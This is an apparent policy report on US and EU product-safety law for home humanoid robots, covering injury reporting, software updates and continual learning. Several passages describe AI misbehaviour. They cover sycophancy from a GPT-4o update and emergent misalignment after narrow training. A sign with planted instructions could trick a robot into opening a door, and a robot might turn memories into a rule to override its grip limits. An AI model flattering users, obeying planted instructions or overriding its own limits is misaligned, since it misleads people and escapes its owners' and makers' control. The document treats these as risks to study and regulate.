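The CPSC's main source of injury data is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). It covers about 70 of the country's more than 5,000 hospital emergency departments and none in 14 states, as the CPSC (2026) acknowledged when it announced a replacement in July. Hospital staff or contractors read emergency records, pick out injuries involving consumer products and enter the details by hand. The CPSC's *Coding Options* gives them five days from the patient's visit to do this.

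In the hot-pan example, the updated robots burn about 15 children a year. If all 15 went to an emergency department, and every department was equally busy, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one appeared in the NEISS data. NEISS works well for stairs and bicycles, which injure many people, but it can easily miss a product in 10,000 homes.

Even if a burn is recorded in the data, it might not be linked to the robot. The system codes types of product, and CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) Archived Annual Data* explains that researchers have to search short written narratives for anything the codes leave out. The record may mention only a pan unless the parent tells the nurse that a robot moved it and the nurse writes that down. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* also cautions that the product in a NEISS record may not have caused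 the injury.

Emergency department staff would be even less likely to ask which software the robot was running. The agency could find out by contacting the family, but it follows up in fewer than 1% of cases, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

The replacement, NEISS-R, is due by early 2027. A contractor will filter electronic health records from 100 hospitals across all 50 states and send the relevant ones to the CPSC. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* reports that the number of records should rise from about 400,000 a year to 2 million. On the same rough assumptions, the chance that the data include at least one of the 15 burns would rise to about 26%. The CPSC will get hospital records faster, but they still won't include the robot's software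 version unless someone wrote it down.

NEISS-R also has a privacy problem much like the robot makers'. The contractor will screen records that include names and addresses, and a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) demanded that the agency suspend the project. Feldman, the acting chairman, told reporters that the contractor would store contact details separately for up to six months, for the rare cases that need a follow-up. He also said that hospitals could choose whether to take part, but Route Fifty reports that hospital officials had been told in a presentation that they were required to.

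Consumers can report dangerous products on the agency's website, SaferProducts.gov. The federal rule on these reports, reproduced by CustomsMobile, calls for the name of the manufacturer or brand owner but requires only a word or phrase to identify the product as a consumer product. The model, serial number and purchase date are optional. The rule does not mention the software version, though a consumer may add any descriptive information. Most owners probably won't know the version, especially if the robot has updated itself since the accident.

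The CPSC is also introducing AI tools to find hazards sooner. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan, White House Re-Submits Commission Nominee* (2026) describes plans to use AI to classify health records and incident reports. A strategy that CPSC staff published in August 2026, which the Commission has not approved, adds automated summaries of injury data. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Modernizes with AI, Raising New Compliance Risks* reports that the agency also intends to search social media and online reviews, and warns that misinformation and bots could cause false alarms.

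For robots, those online sources may be more useful than hospital records. Before anyone is burned, an owner might post that the robot "started putting pans on the coffee table after Tuesday's update", which describes the behaviour and gives a clue to the version. A dozen similar posts would give the agency good reason to contact the maker. The agency would need the maker's help to confirm the pattern, because only the maker can use each robot's serial number and the date of each event to identify the model running at the time.

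## What must be reported, by whom and how fast

A robot maker will often find a dangerous pattern in its logs before the CPSC can find it in hospital records or online reviews. US law therefore requires the company to report the danger to the CPSC, in many cases before anyone gets hurt. EU law imposes several separate reporting duties, some of which begin only after an injury or a cyberattack.

### The four triggers in section 15(b)

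The main US duty is in section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. The U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* lists four situations in which a company must "immediately inform" the CPSC:

- The product breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which the CPSC has formally relied.
- It breaks any other rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces.
- It contains a defect that could create a substantial product hazard.
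- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

Most reports about home robots will concern a defect or an unreasonable risk, because no mandatory standard covers these robots specifically. Failing a voluntary standard such as UL 3300 is reportable in itself only if the CPSC has ended a rulemaking, or withdrawn a rule, because it judged that standard good enough. The agency's current leadership prefers voluntary standards, so this could happen with UL 3300 one day.

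Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must all report. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulation, a distributor or retailer can do so by telephoning the agency, or by writing to the maker and sending the agency a copy. A retailer that learns of a hazard from the maker must report it unless the maker confirms that it has already reported the hazard itself. A company that supplies only the foundation model is probably outside section 15(b), though state AI laws may require other reports from it.

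The duty to report begins when a company has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that one of the four situations exists. Under the regulation, companies should not wait for certainty, an injury or an accurate estimate of the risk, and should report if in doubt. A company can deny in its report that the product is defective.

This threshold is much lower than the 95% confidence a statistician might want. Even a single misplaced hot pan, which is weak evidence in a staged release, may be reportable because it could cause severe burns whichever version of the model put it there. The company must report a defect that could contribute to severe burns unless it has investigated and concluded that the information is not reportable.

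### What the company is presumed to know

Under 16 CFR 1115.11, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as having information once it reaches an employee who should be able to appreciate its significance. An engineer who reviews clips of collisions clearly qualifies. A teleoperator employed by the maker probably does too, at least after taking control of a robot to move a hot pan away from a child. Relevant information from abroad also counts, so a burn in Munich can start the U.S. reporting period for the same robot sold in Chicago.

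The agency also presumes that a company knows what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. This presumption can apply even when software, rather than an employee, flagged a clip. If a parent complains that the robot left a pan on the coffee table and the maker has the video, the maker can't claim ignorance just because nobody watched it.

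This adds to a maker's incentive to record little, because a company that keeps no logs can't find near misses in them. But the agency compares every company with a reasonable and prudent manufacturer. A company must also evaluate information that it "reasonably should have obtained", so it could still be liable if it switches off logging to avoid bad news. If most makers record collisions and hazards, one that chose not to will struggle to show that it was prudent. Civil penalties apply to "knowing" violations, which include cases where the company would have known if it had taken due care.

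That answer is only partly convincing. The due-care rule mentions complaints and other claims that have already reached the company, and section 15(b) applies to a company that "obtains" information. A maker whose robots record nothing, and whose customers never notice the pans, can fairly argue that it obtained none. The regulation therefore works better against a company that ignores its logs than against one that never kept any. A minimum logging requirement would address this more directly, and the EU will require one for software that performs safety functions in machinery.

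CPSC staff count early reporting in a company's favour when they consider whether to recommend its plan for fixing the product.

### From the first clip to the report

The Act requires companies to report "immediately", and 16 CFR 1115.14 sets time limits for this, not counting weekends and holidays. Information should normally reach the chief executive, or whoever is responsible for reporting, within five days of reaching an employee who understands it. The company then has up to ten days to investigate, unless it can justify taking longer. It must report within 24 hours of having enough information, even if the investigation is unfinished.

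These limits date from 1978, with amendments in 1992. The CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists a July 2026 entry titled "Removal of Obsolete or Unnecessary Requirements", so a company should check the current text before relying on the last permitted day.

Suppose the maker in the hot-pan example sends the bad update to all 10,000 robots on the evening of Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
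|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | Software flags a hot pan within reach, and an engineer watches the clip | The five days begin |
| Friday 5 March | Reviewers have confirmed six such events, and the reporting officer sees the results | The 24 hours probably begin |
| Monday 8 March | The maker files its report | On time |
| Wednesday 24 March | A slower maker has used all five days, all ten days and the final 24 hours | Last possible day, if nothing was reportable sooner |

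The old software misplaced a pan about once every five days. At that rate, the chance of at least six events in four days would be about one in 5,000. By Friday, the maker would have good evidence that the update had made the robots more dangerous, and it would be hard to justify another two weeks of investigation. If it waited until 24 March, the fleet would leave about 44 more pans within reach after the first clip. If one misplaced pan in 50 burns a child, the chance of at least one burn in that time is about 59%.

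The maker could prevent most of those events by rolling back the update on Friday, but it would still have to report, because Section 15(b) has no exception for hazards a company has already fixed. The only exception is for a company that actually knows the CPSC has adequate information about the hazard.

The first report can be a phone call, which the company should confirm in writing within 48 hours. A full report follows, with test results, complaints, the number of products, any changes to the design and a chronology that starts with the first relevant information. The chronology could be awkward for this maker, because the old software also left about 73 pans a year within reach and the company would have to explain why it never reported this. The regulation's list of what to report includes model numbers, serial numbers and date codes, but not software versions. A robot maker should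 include the versions anyway, because the serial number alone won't show which foundation model was running.

### What late reporting costs

One of the largest recent penalties for late reporting involved a treadmill. According to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), the company received at least 874 reports between March 2018 and October 2022 of a Horizon treadmill unexpectedly accelerating, stopping or changing speed. At least 71 mentioned an injury. Johnson changed its production in February 2021 and again in September, but incidents continued. Johnson and the agency announced a recall on 27 October 2022, more than four and a half years after the first reports. The penalty followed in August 2026.

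The regulation lists safety-related production and design changes among the information a company should evaluate when deciding whether to report. An over-the-air update that stops a robot from leaving pans within reach is such a change, and its release notes and test results would help the CPSC establish when the company knew about the hazard. Most safety improvements won't be reportable, but a maker that fixes a serious hazard without reporting it creates evidence against itself.

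Johnson's corporate group had already paid a $3 million civil penalty in 2015 over exercise machines, according to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty* (2015). The CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty* describes another case, about treadmill control panels.

This time the settlement also requires the company to appoint a product safety professional, analyse incident data to decide what to report, and submit annual reports for three years. Feldman (2026) explained in *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* that the agency now seeks such terms when fines alone have not corrected a repeat offender. A similar settlement could require a robot maker to review its logs, which the general rules do not clearly require.

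Johnson's penalty was close to the legal maximum. The CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) caps penalties at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series. Each product can count as a separate violation, so a maker that failed to report a hazard in 10,000 robots could reach the series cap with just 143 of them. If it had sold all 10,000 for $20,000 each, the maximum penalty would be less than 9% of the revenue from them.

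Penalties this large are not unusual. *CPSC Compliance*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, counts at least five above $15 million since 2023 for failing to report immediately. The exercise company Peloton paid more than the cap for a related series of violations, but its settlement also covered distributing treadmills after a recall, according to the CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

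The caps are due to rise with inflation. The U.S. Code required the CPSC to publish new ones by 1 December 2026, for violations after 1 January 2027, but none seem to have appeared by 5 December. The increase applies from the January after publication, so if the CPSC publishes the new caps in 2027, they may not take effect until 2028.

The Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act, a bill in Congress that Senator Peter Welch (2026) outlined in August, would change the penalties much more. It would abolish the cap on a series of violations, raise the basic maximum per violation from $100,000 to $250,000 and adjust it every year. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced the House version on 20 November (*Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection*, 2026). If the bill passed, the theoretical maximum for 10,000 robots would be $2.5 billion, though the agency would have to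 consider the seriousness of the violation and the size of the company.

### The Figure lawsuit and tests before sale

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

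According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Gruendel alleges in his complaint that the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain in impact tests, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that the tests took place in July 2025, after the chief executive had asked what it would take to put Figure's robots in homes. The law firm DDG adds an allegation that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and tracking near misses.

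In a statement reproduced in full in Landes's *The Steel-Door Warning*, Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

Section 15(b) covers test reports and engineering data, but a high force reading alone doesn't make test results reportable, just as a sharp blade doesn't make a knife defective. If the allegations are true, the force test shows how badly the robot could hurt someone, and the refrigerator incident suggests that it could use dangerous force when nobody wanted it to. Together they would make a much stronger case for reporting, particularly if the robot could not reliably detect people nearby.

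Figure could hardly claim that the information had not reached the right person. As head of product safety, Gruendel could understand an impact test, and he says he repeatedly warned the chief executive and the chief engineer. The alleged lack of an incident-reporting system would not help Figure either, because the CPSC would still consider what a reasonable company would have known.

Figure's best answer is probably that section 15(b) applies only to consumer products "distributed in commerce". A prototype that stays in the laboratory is neither in a consumer's home nor on sale, and workplace safety law protects the employees near it. Figure 02 was also mainly an industrial robot. Based on these accounts, Figure probably did not have to report the tests to the CPSC in July 2025.

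The position would change once the company distributed a home robot with the same hazard. The duty to report could arise with the first delivery because the company would already have the information in its files, and there would be little reason to allow it another ten days to investigate. A redesign might make the old tests irrelevant. Figure 03 has softer surfaces than Figure 02, for example, but the company would need to show that padding and other changes had dealt with the force that Gruendel measured.

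Robots placed in homes for trials fall between these cases. A company has a weaker argument that it has not distributed the robots if it delivers them to ordinary families for months, even free of charge, than if its own employees supervise them. The safest approach is to review all serious test results before the first robot leaves the company's control, because a hazard the company would have to report right after delivery is a good reason to hold the robot back.

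### Reporting in the European Union

Article 20 of the General Product Safety Regulation requires a manufacturer to report an accident caused by its product if someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health or safety. The manufacturer must report the accident "without undue delay" after learning of it, through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about accidents they learn of.

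Unlike the regulation's complaints register, the Article 20 duty can apply to robots that also fall under machinery or radio equipment law, unless those laws contain an equivalent duty. But it applies only after an accident, so six hot pans within a toddler's reach would not trigger it. In the United States, they would probably have to be reported by Monday.

The Machinery Regulation partly fills that gap from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not meet the requirements must correct the problem immediately, and must also inform the national authorities immediately if the machine presents a risk to health or safety. The six pans might well qualify. But the manufacturer would have to decide that the robot breached a safety requirement, and the regulation has no equivalent of the American ten-day limit on investigating.

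The AI Act sets more exact deadlines. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health that the AI "directly or indirectly" led to, which should cover a child seriously hurt by pulling down a pan that a robot left on a low table. The equivalent rules for high-risk AI in machinery are due by August 2028, and their deadlines could differ.

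Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A maker of robots with over-the-air updates therefore needs to preserve the faulty model, its settings and its logs before it sends out a fix. If the model runs in the cloud, the maker may also need the developer to keep the old version.

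The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents affecting the products' security since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either one, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. Weekends count toward these deadlines. The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

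The Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to send a warning within one day if an intruder uses a flaw in the robot's network software to take control of its arms, but it does not apply if the robot makes the same movement because of a mistake in its training. It is less clear whether the Act covers planted instructions, such as a sign that tricks the robot's model into opening the front door, but a regulator could reasonably treat the model's weakness as a vulnerability.

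### The American rule for automated cars

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a standing general order that requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Since a 2025 amendment, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. They report many less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

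| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(b) | Possible serious defect, unreasonable risk or breach of a rule | 24 hours after having enough information | CPSC | Usually nothing before a recall or warning |
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 20 | Death or serious harm caused by a product | Without undue delay | National authority | Alerts about dangerous products, not the reports |
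| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving high-risk AI | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death | National authority | No general public register |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warnings to users, sometimes to the public |
| NHTSA standing order | Listed crash with an automated system in use | Five days or monthly, depending on the crash | NHTSA | Crash data with some details removed |

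Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, companies don't have to decide whether a crash involved a defect before reporting it. This removes much of the judgement that makes section 15(b) difficult to apply. A similar order for robots could require companies to report any injury caused by a robot that needs medical treatment, along with the software version and whether a teleoperator was in control. The CPSC may already be able to issue one, because the Consumer Product Safety Act lets it demand written reports by general order for a specific regulatory or enforcement purpose.

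NHTSA warns that companies with better access to vehicle data may report more crashes. It also warns that its totals do not account for how far each company's vehicles have driven. Robot reports would have a similar gap unless makers also reported how many tasks their robots had performed. A crash-reporting order also leaves out near misses, so it would add to section 15(b) but could not replace it.

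### Confidential reports and what other makers can learn

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what the CPSC can publish about an identifiable company. The agency must normally give the company 15 days' notice before publishing, though the older regulation on section 15(b) reports still refers to 30 days. The agency must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair.

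Section 15(b) reports have additional protection from disclosure. The CPSC can disclose one only if it has filed a formal complaint about the product, accepted a settlement that provides a remedy, obtained the company's consent, or published a finding that public health and safety requires faster disclosure. Consumers' reports on SaferProducts.gov are exempt from these limits, so an owner's account of an incident involving a robot and a hot pan can become public while the maker's much better evidence stays confidential.

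A good argument for some confidentiality is that a company is more likely to report an uncertain hazard early if the report won't immediately appear in the news. Some of those hazards will turn out to be false alarms. The CPSC's leadership denies that the agency works under a "gag rule", and points to the record number of safety warnings it has issued without companies' agreement. But the agency usually issues a warning after it has concluded that a product is dangerous, so the public may never learn about near misses that don't lead to a warning or recall.

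The confidentiality of reports to the CPSC is a particular problem for robots because different makers may adapt the same foundation model. Suppose two companies do so, and one finds that its robots put hot pans on low tables when the worktop is full. The other company's robots may well do the same, but that company won't see the report that would prompt it to check. The agency could describe the hazard without naming the maker, though with so few home humanoids on the market, people could probably guess which maker it was.

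If the first company told the model's developer about the problem, the developer could warn both companies. Makers could also agree to publish the conditions that led to a near miss, without releasing customers' video or details of their own models. To set up the same test in its own kitchen, another company would need to know only where the table was, that the worktop was full and what the robot was told to do.

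## When a software update makes a new product

Some over-the-air updates correct a known hazard and count as recalls, but most fix ordinary bugs, add skills or install a better model. After one of these updates, the robot may no longer behave like the one the maker assessed before sale. Under EU law, a large enough change after sale is a "substantial modification", and the modified robot is treated as a new product that needs a new conformity assessment. US law has no general equivalent for household goods.

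### The European tests

The European Commission's general guidance on product rules, which it revised in 2022, covers software as well as physical changes. Under this guidance, an update makes a product new if it meets all of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.
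- Someone makes the updated product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

The guidance treats other updates as maintenance, provided they do not affect the product's compliance with the law.

The last condition is hard to apply to a robot already in someone's home. According to the guidance, a company can place each individual product on the market only once, and an over-the-air update does not transfer the robot to anyone. A maker could argue that updates to robots already sold therefore never meet the condition. An authority could reply that machinery law also covers putting a machine into service, meaning its first use, and that the owner first uses the "new" robot after the update. The authority's reading seems better, because under the maker's, the guidance on software updates would cover little beyond refurbished and resold goods.

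The dispute matters less while the maker is still selling the robot. Every unit must comply when it is first sold, so a maker that ships new robots with the new model needs an assessment that covers that model.

The definition in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) is narrower than the Commission's guidance. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength. This wording suits a factory that fits a stronger motor to a press much better than it suits a home robot, because the remedy for a bad model is often more training.

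The AI Act uses a broader test for high-risk systems (the amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A change is substantial, even if it does not increase risk, when the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

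The AI Act's test for substantial modification will probably never apply directly to a robot that counts as machinery. The European Union's Digital Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law by August 2028. The list includes Article 17, which requires procedures for managing modifications, but not Article 43, which requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The maker may therefore have to document its changes without having to assess the robot again.

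The Cyber Resilience Act has its own version of this test for connected products. Its preamble, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, joins the first two conditions with "or", while the Commission's guidance uses "and". An update that increases the cybersecurity risk can therefore be a substantial modification even if the robot's purpose stays the same. A security update that lowers the risk without changing the purpose is not a substantial modification.

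It is also unclear how early a maker must have foreseen a change for it not to count as a substantial modification of machinery. A company plans every update it sends, so it could claim that none of its own updates count. The Machinery Regulation's preamble suggests otherwise, since it says the risk assessment should address updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market or into service. An update first planned two years later would not meet that description.

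### A bug fix, a cooking skill and a new base model

| Update | Commission guidance | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, where it applies directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | No | No | No |
| Cooking added | Yes, unless the risk assessment foresaw it | Probably, if it needs new protective functions | Yes, unless planned in the first assessment |
| Base model replaced, same advertised chores | Only if the risk rises in an unforeseen way | Usually not | Yes, if it affects compliance and was not planned |

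Suppose the robot freezes when two people speak at once, and the maker fixes the speech software. The robot still does the same chores, so this is maintenance under every version of the test. A fix that loosened a safety limit would be harder to classify. For example, a maker might stop an arm from jerking by letting it move faster, which would also make it hit harder.

A cooking update is harder to treat as maintenance. If a robot sold for folding towels learns to use the hob, it gains a function and brings new hazards, mainly burns and fire. Under the Commission's guidance, whether the update makes it a new product depends on the original risk assessment. A maker that studied those hazards and designed safeguards for them before the first sale could add cooking later without the robot counting as a new product. A sentence saying that future versions may do more chores should not be enough,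 because it contains no assessment of risk. However, the guidance doesn't specify how detailed the assessment must be.

Under the Machinery Regulation, the cooking update would probably also count as substantial if the robot needed a new function to stop it carrying hot pans near a child. Software can be a safety component under the Regulation, so a protective device need not be a physical guard. The definition depends on what protection the new risk requires, even if the maker adds none and argues that none was necessary.

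Replacing the base model is the hardest case. Figure did something similar in development when it moved from Helix 02 to Helix 2.5, which it trained from random starting weights. If a maker replaced the base model in robots already in homes and advertised the same chores as before, the main question would be whether the risk had risen. The maker would have to test the new model to find out, so deciding whether an assessment was needed would involve much of the work of doing one.

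Even if the tests showed that the new model left hot pans within a toddler's reach ten times as often, the change might not count as substantial under the Machinery Regulation, because the obvious remedy would be more training or a return to the old model, and neither is a guard. A new balance network is more likely to count, because the definition mentions measures to ensure stability.

If an update is a substantial modification, the maker must repeat the conformity assessment before releasing it. The maker can often do this itself, but an outside body must assess some robots. An update that is not a substantial modification can still be unlawful if it makes the robot unsafe, and the maker would then have to correct it.

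### Why retraining differs from a patch

A patch to ordinary code changes particular lines, so engineers can read those lines, trace which functions use them and rerun the relevant tests. Mistakes still get through, but engineers have a sensible place to look for them.

Many of a robot's skills share the same parameters in its neural network, so training that improves towel folding can also change how the robot handles pans. Under the Commission's guidance, a maker can keep old test results for anything a modification does not affect, but must show that they are still valid. This requirement is reasonable for a patch, but it is much harder to meet for a retrained model.

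The European Union's Machinery Regulation lets authorities demand source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance. But it defines source code as software written so that people can understand it, and model weights do not fit that definition. Test results and a runnable copy of the model would be more useful to inspectors.

Language models provide some of the clearest evidence of unintended changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the results of its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI also suspected that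 several changes that each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far from the subject of that training. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers chose bad training data on purpose, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how often a careful company's update will go wrong.

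Robot models can also lose abilities in training. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how training a vision-language model to control a robot can overwrite the links it had learned between images and words. A home robot may rely on those links to recognise that a pan is hot or that a person nearby is a child. This loss occurs while developers turn a general model into a robot model, so it is only indirect evidence about updates to a finished product, but later training adjusts weights in the same way.

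A maker can look for such losses by testing every skill again, but this takes many trials. Suppose a robot has 200 skills and normally succeeds at each 95% of the time. The maker needs about 340 trials of a skill with the new model, and a similar number of results from the old one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 90% with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Testing all 200 skills would take 68,000 new trials, or 34 days for a hundred robots each doing 20 tasks a day. Even if nothing had changed, about ten skills would appear to have got worse by chance.

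Those trials could still miss the hot-pan problem. Even if all 68,000 were kitchen tasks, a new model that misplaced a pan once in 100,000 tasks would have about an even chance of misplacing none during the trials. Simulation can provide many more trials, but they help only if the simulation reproduces the situations in which the robot goes wrong. A staged release can then catch some of the problems that both kinds of test miss.

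Makers can also limit how much of the robot's behavior an update changes. One method is to freeze the existing weights and train a small additional module for the new skill. When the module is off, the robot runs the same model as before, so the old evidence remains valid for the old skills. The maker then has to test the new module and whatever decides when to switch it on. This should work better for adding a skill such as cooking than for replacing the base model, because a replacement doesn't keep the existing weights.

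### Robots that keep learning in the home

Everything so far assumes that the maker sends out an update on a particular day. A robot that learns in its owner's home may change a little every day, and after a year, 10,000 robots that left the factory with the same model could all behave differently.

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parts of a foundation-model robot that change at different speeds. Its weights may drift slowly, its memory of events changes quickly, and its library of skills grows in steps. After such changes, a version number or a digital fingerprint of the original weights no longer identifies the robot in its current state.

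A robot's behaviour can change even if its model's weights do not. For example, a robot that remembers that its owner likes pans on the low table will act differently from an identical robot without that memory. Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback as forms of the "adaptiveness" that the AI Act includes in its definition of an AI system. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on systems whose behaviour changes while they run.

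European law does not forbid this kind of learning. Under the AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. According to the Machinery Regulation's preamble, the original risk assessment should cover risks from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. A maker could therefore set limits at the start, such as allowing the robot to learn where dishes go but not to change its grip force.

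The limits become hard to apply when many small changes add up. Each night's learning may be too minor to count as a substantial modification, yet the robot might behave very differently after a year. A sensible maker would compare the robot with the version it originally assessed, because comparing it only with yesterday's version could miss slow drift. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents whose changes in behaviour cannot be traced do not currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. This conclusion does not rule out a robot that keeps good records of what it learned, when and from what.

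Responsibility is also unclear when the owner teaches the robot. The Commission's guidance does not treat end users as businesses with duties under product law, and the General Product Safety Regulation does not count changes that consumers make for their own use as substantial modifications. But a maker that sells a robot designed to learn from its owner has planned for that learning, so it should not be able to blame the owner for every result.

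Individual learning also weakens the evidence from the fleet. When robots have the same weights, the maker can pool their clean records, and the full fleet reaches 3 million tasks in 15 days. A robot with its own weights would need about 411 years to complete that many. The maker could still learn something from the other robots' records, but less as their weights diverged.

Qin and colleagues propose keeping what a robot may do fixed while letting its abilities change. The maker or operator would write down the robot's purpose, its permissions, the bodies it may use and who may update it. A separate monitor would check the effect of each proposed action against this document. The robot could learn freely within its limits, but an authorised person would have to sign digitally to expand them or to replace the model's supplier. The supplier requirement would help when a cloud provider changes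 a model without changing its name.

Stored memories need checking because a robot could use them to give itself new permissions. It might learn to grip more gently around a particular glass shelf, which is harmless, but it could also turn that experience into a general rule to override its grip limits whenever it was unsure.

Their proposal handles permissions better than judgement. A robot allowed to put pans on tables could still choose a low table next to a toddler, and the monitor wouldn't stop it unless someone had written a rule for that situation. The researchers built the system they use as their main example. They acknowledge that its protection depends on correctly identifying the effects of actions, which is an unsolved problem for the full range of actions.

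The simplest answer for now is to avoid changing the model's weights in the home. The robot can send permitted recordings to the maker, which retrains one model centrally, tests it and releases it to the whole fleet. Owners would wait longer for improvements, and the robot would adapt less to each home, but the maker would know which model every robot was running.

### Approving changes in advance

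If every improved model needed a full assessment, makers would release fewer improvements, including fewer that make robots safer. Regulators of medical devices and cars have tried to avoid this by agreeing in advance on how a maker may change its software.

| Scheme | What the maker submits | Who checks | What stops an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes, test methods, pass marks and an assessment of the risks | FDA | A failed test, or a change outside the plan |
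| UN Regulation 156 | Evidence of its update process, and updates that affect approved systems | Vehicle approval authority | No valid certificate, or a missing approval for that update |
| ISO 24089 | Nothing by default; internal records if someone audits it | The maker, sometimes an outside auditor | A failed check in the maker's own process |
| ARC-2 (proposal) | A certified baseline, measurements and thresholds | A certifier and an oversight body, not yet specified | Behaviour too far from the baseline |

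In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update.

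FDA reviewers examine the plan along with the device. If they authorise both, the manufacturer can release changes that follow the plan without a new application. It should not release a retrained model that misses the plan's pass marks. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The plan also has to state whether an update will be the same for every device or adapt to local conditions, which a regulator would also want to know about a home robot that learns.

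Such a plan works best when the device has a narrow job. If software looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, the manufacturer can collect scans with known answers and require the new version to do at least as well as the old one. A robot maker could do the same for each chore and add tests for hazards common to many chores, such as hot objects near children. The tests would never be complete, but the regulator would see them before the first update, and the maker could not lower the pass mark after a disappointing result.

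For road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to first show an approval authority that it has a sound system for managing software updates. The certificate for that system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must know which software each vehicle has, which other systems an update might affect and whether the update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. The manufacturer can release other updates without separate approval. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

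The regulation also requires that a vehicle have enough power to finish an update, and that it return to the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. These rules would suit humanoids well. A humanoid also should not start replacing its balance software while standing on stairs, because it could fall.

It is less clear how a robot maker would identify the systems that an update affects. In a car, new radio software should not affect the brakes, and engineers can check whether it does. In a robot with one model for all its movements, nearly every update could affect nearly every skill. UN Regulation 156 also depends on an existing system of vehicle approval, so a country could not apply it to home robots just by changing a few words.

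ISO 24089, a voluntary standard published in 2023, describes the engineering of software updates for vehicles. It covers the company's organisation, the systems that distribute the software, the preparation of each update package and its release to vehicles. A robot company could adopt much of it now. Doing so would help ensure that the right software reached the right robot, but would not establish that the new model was safe around children.

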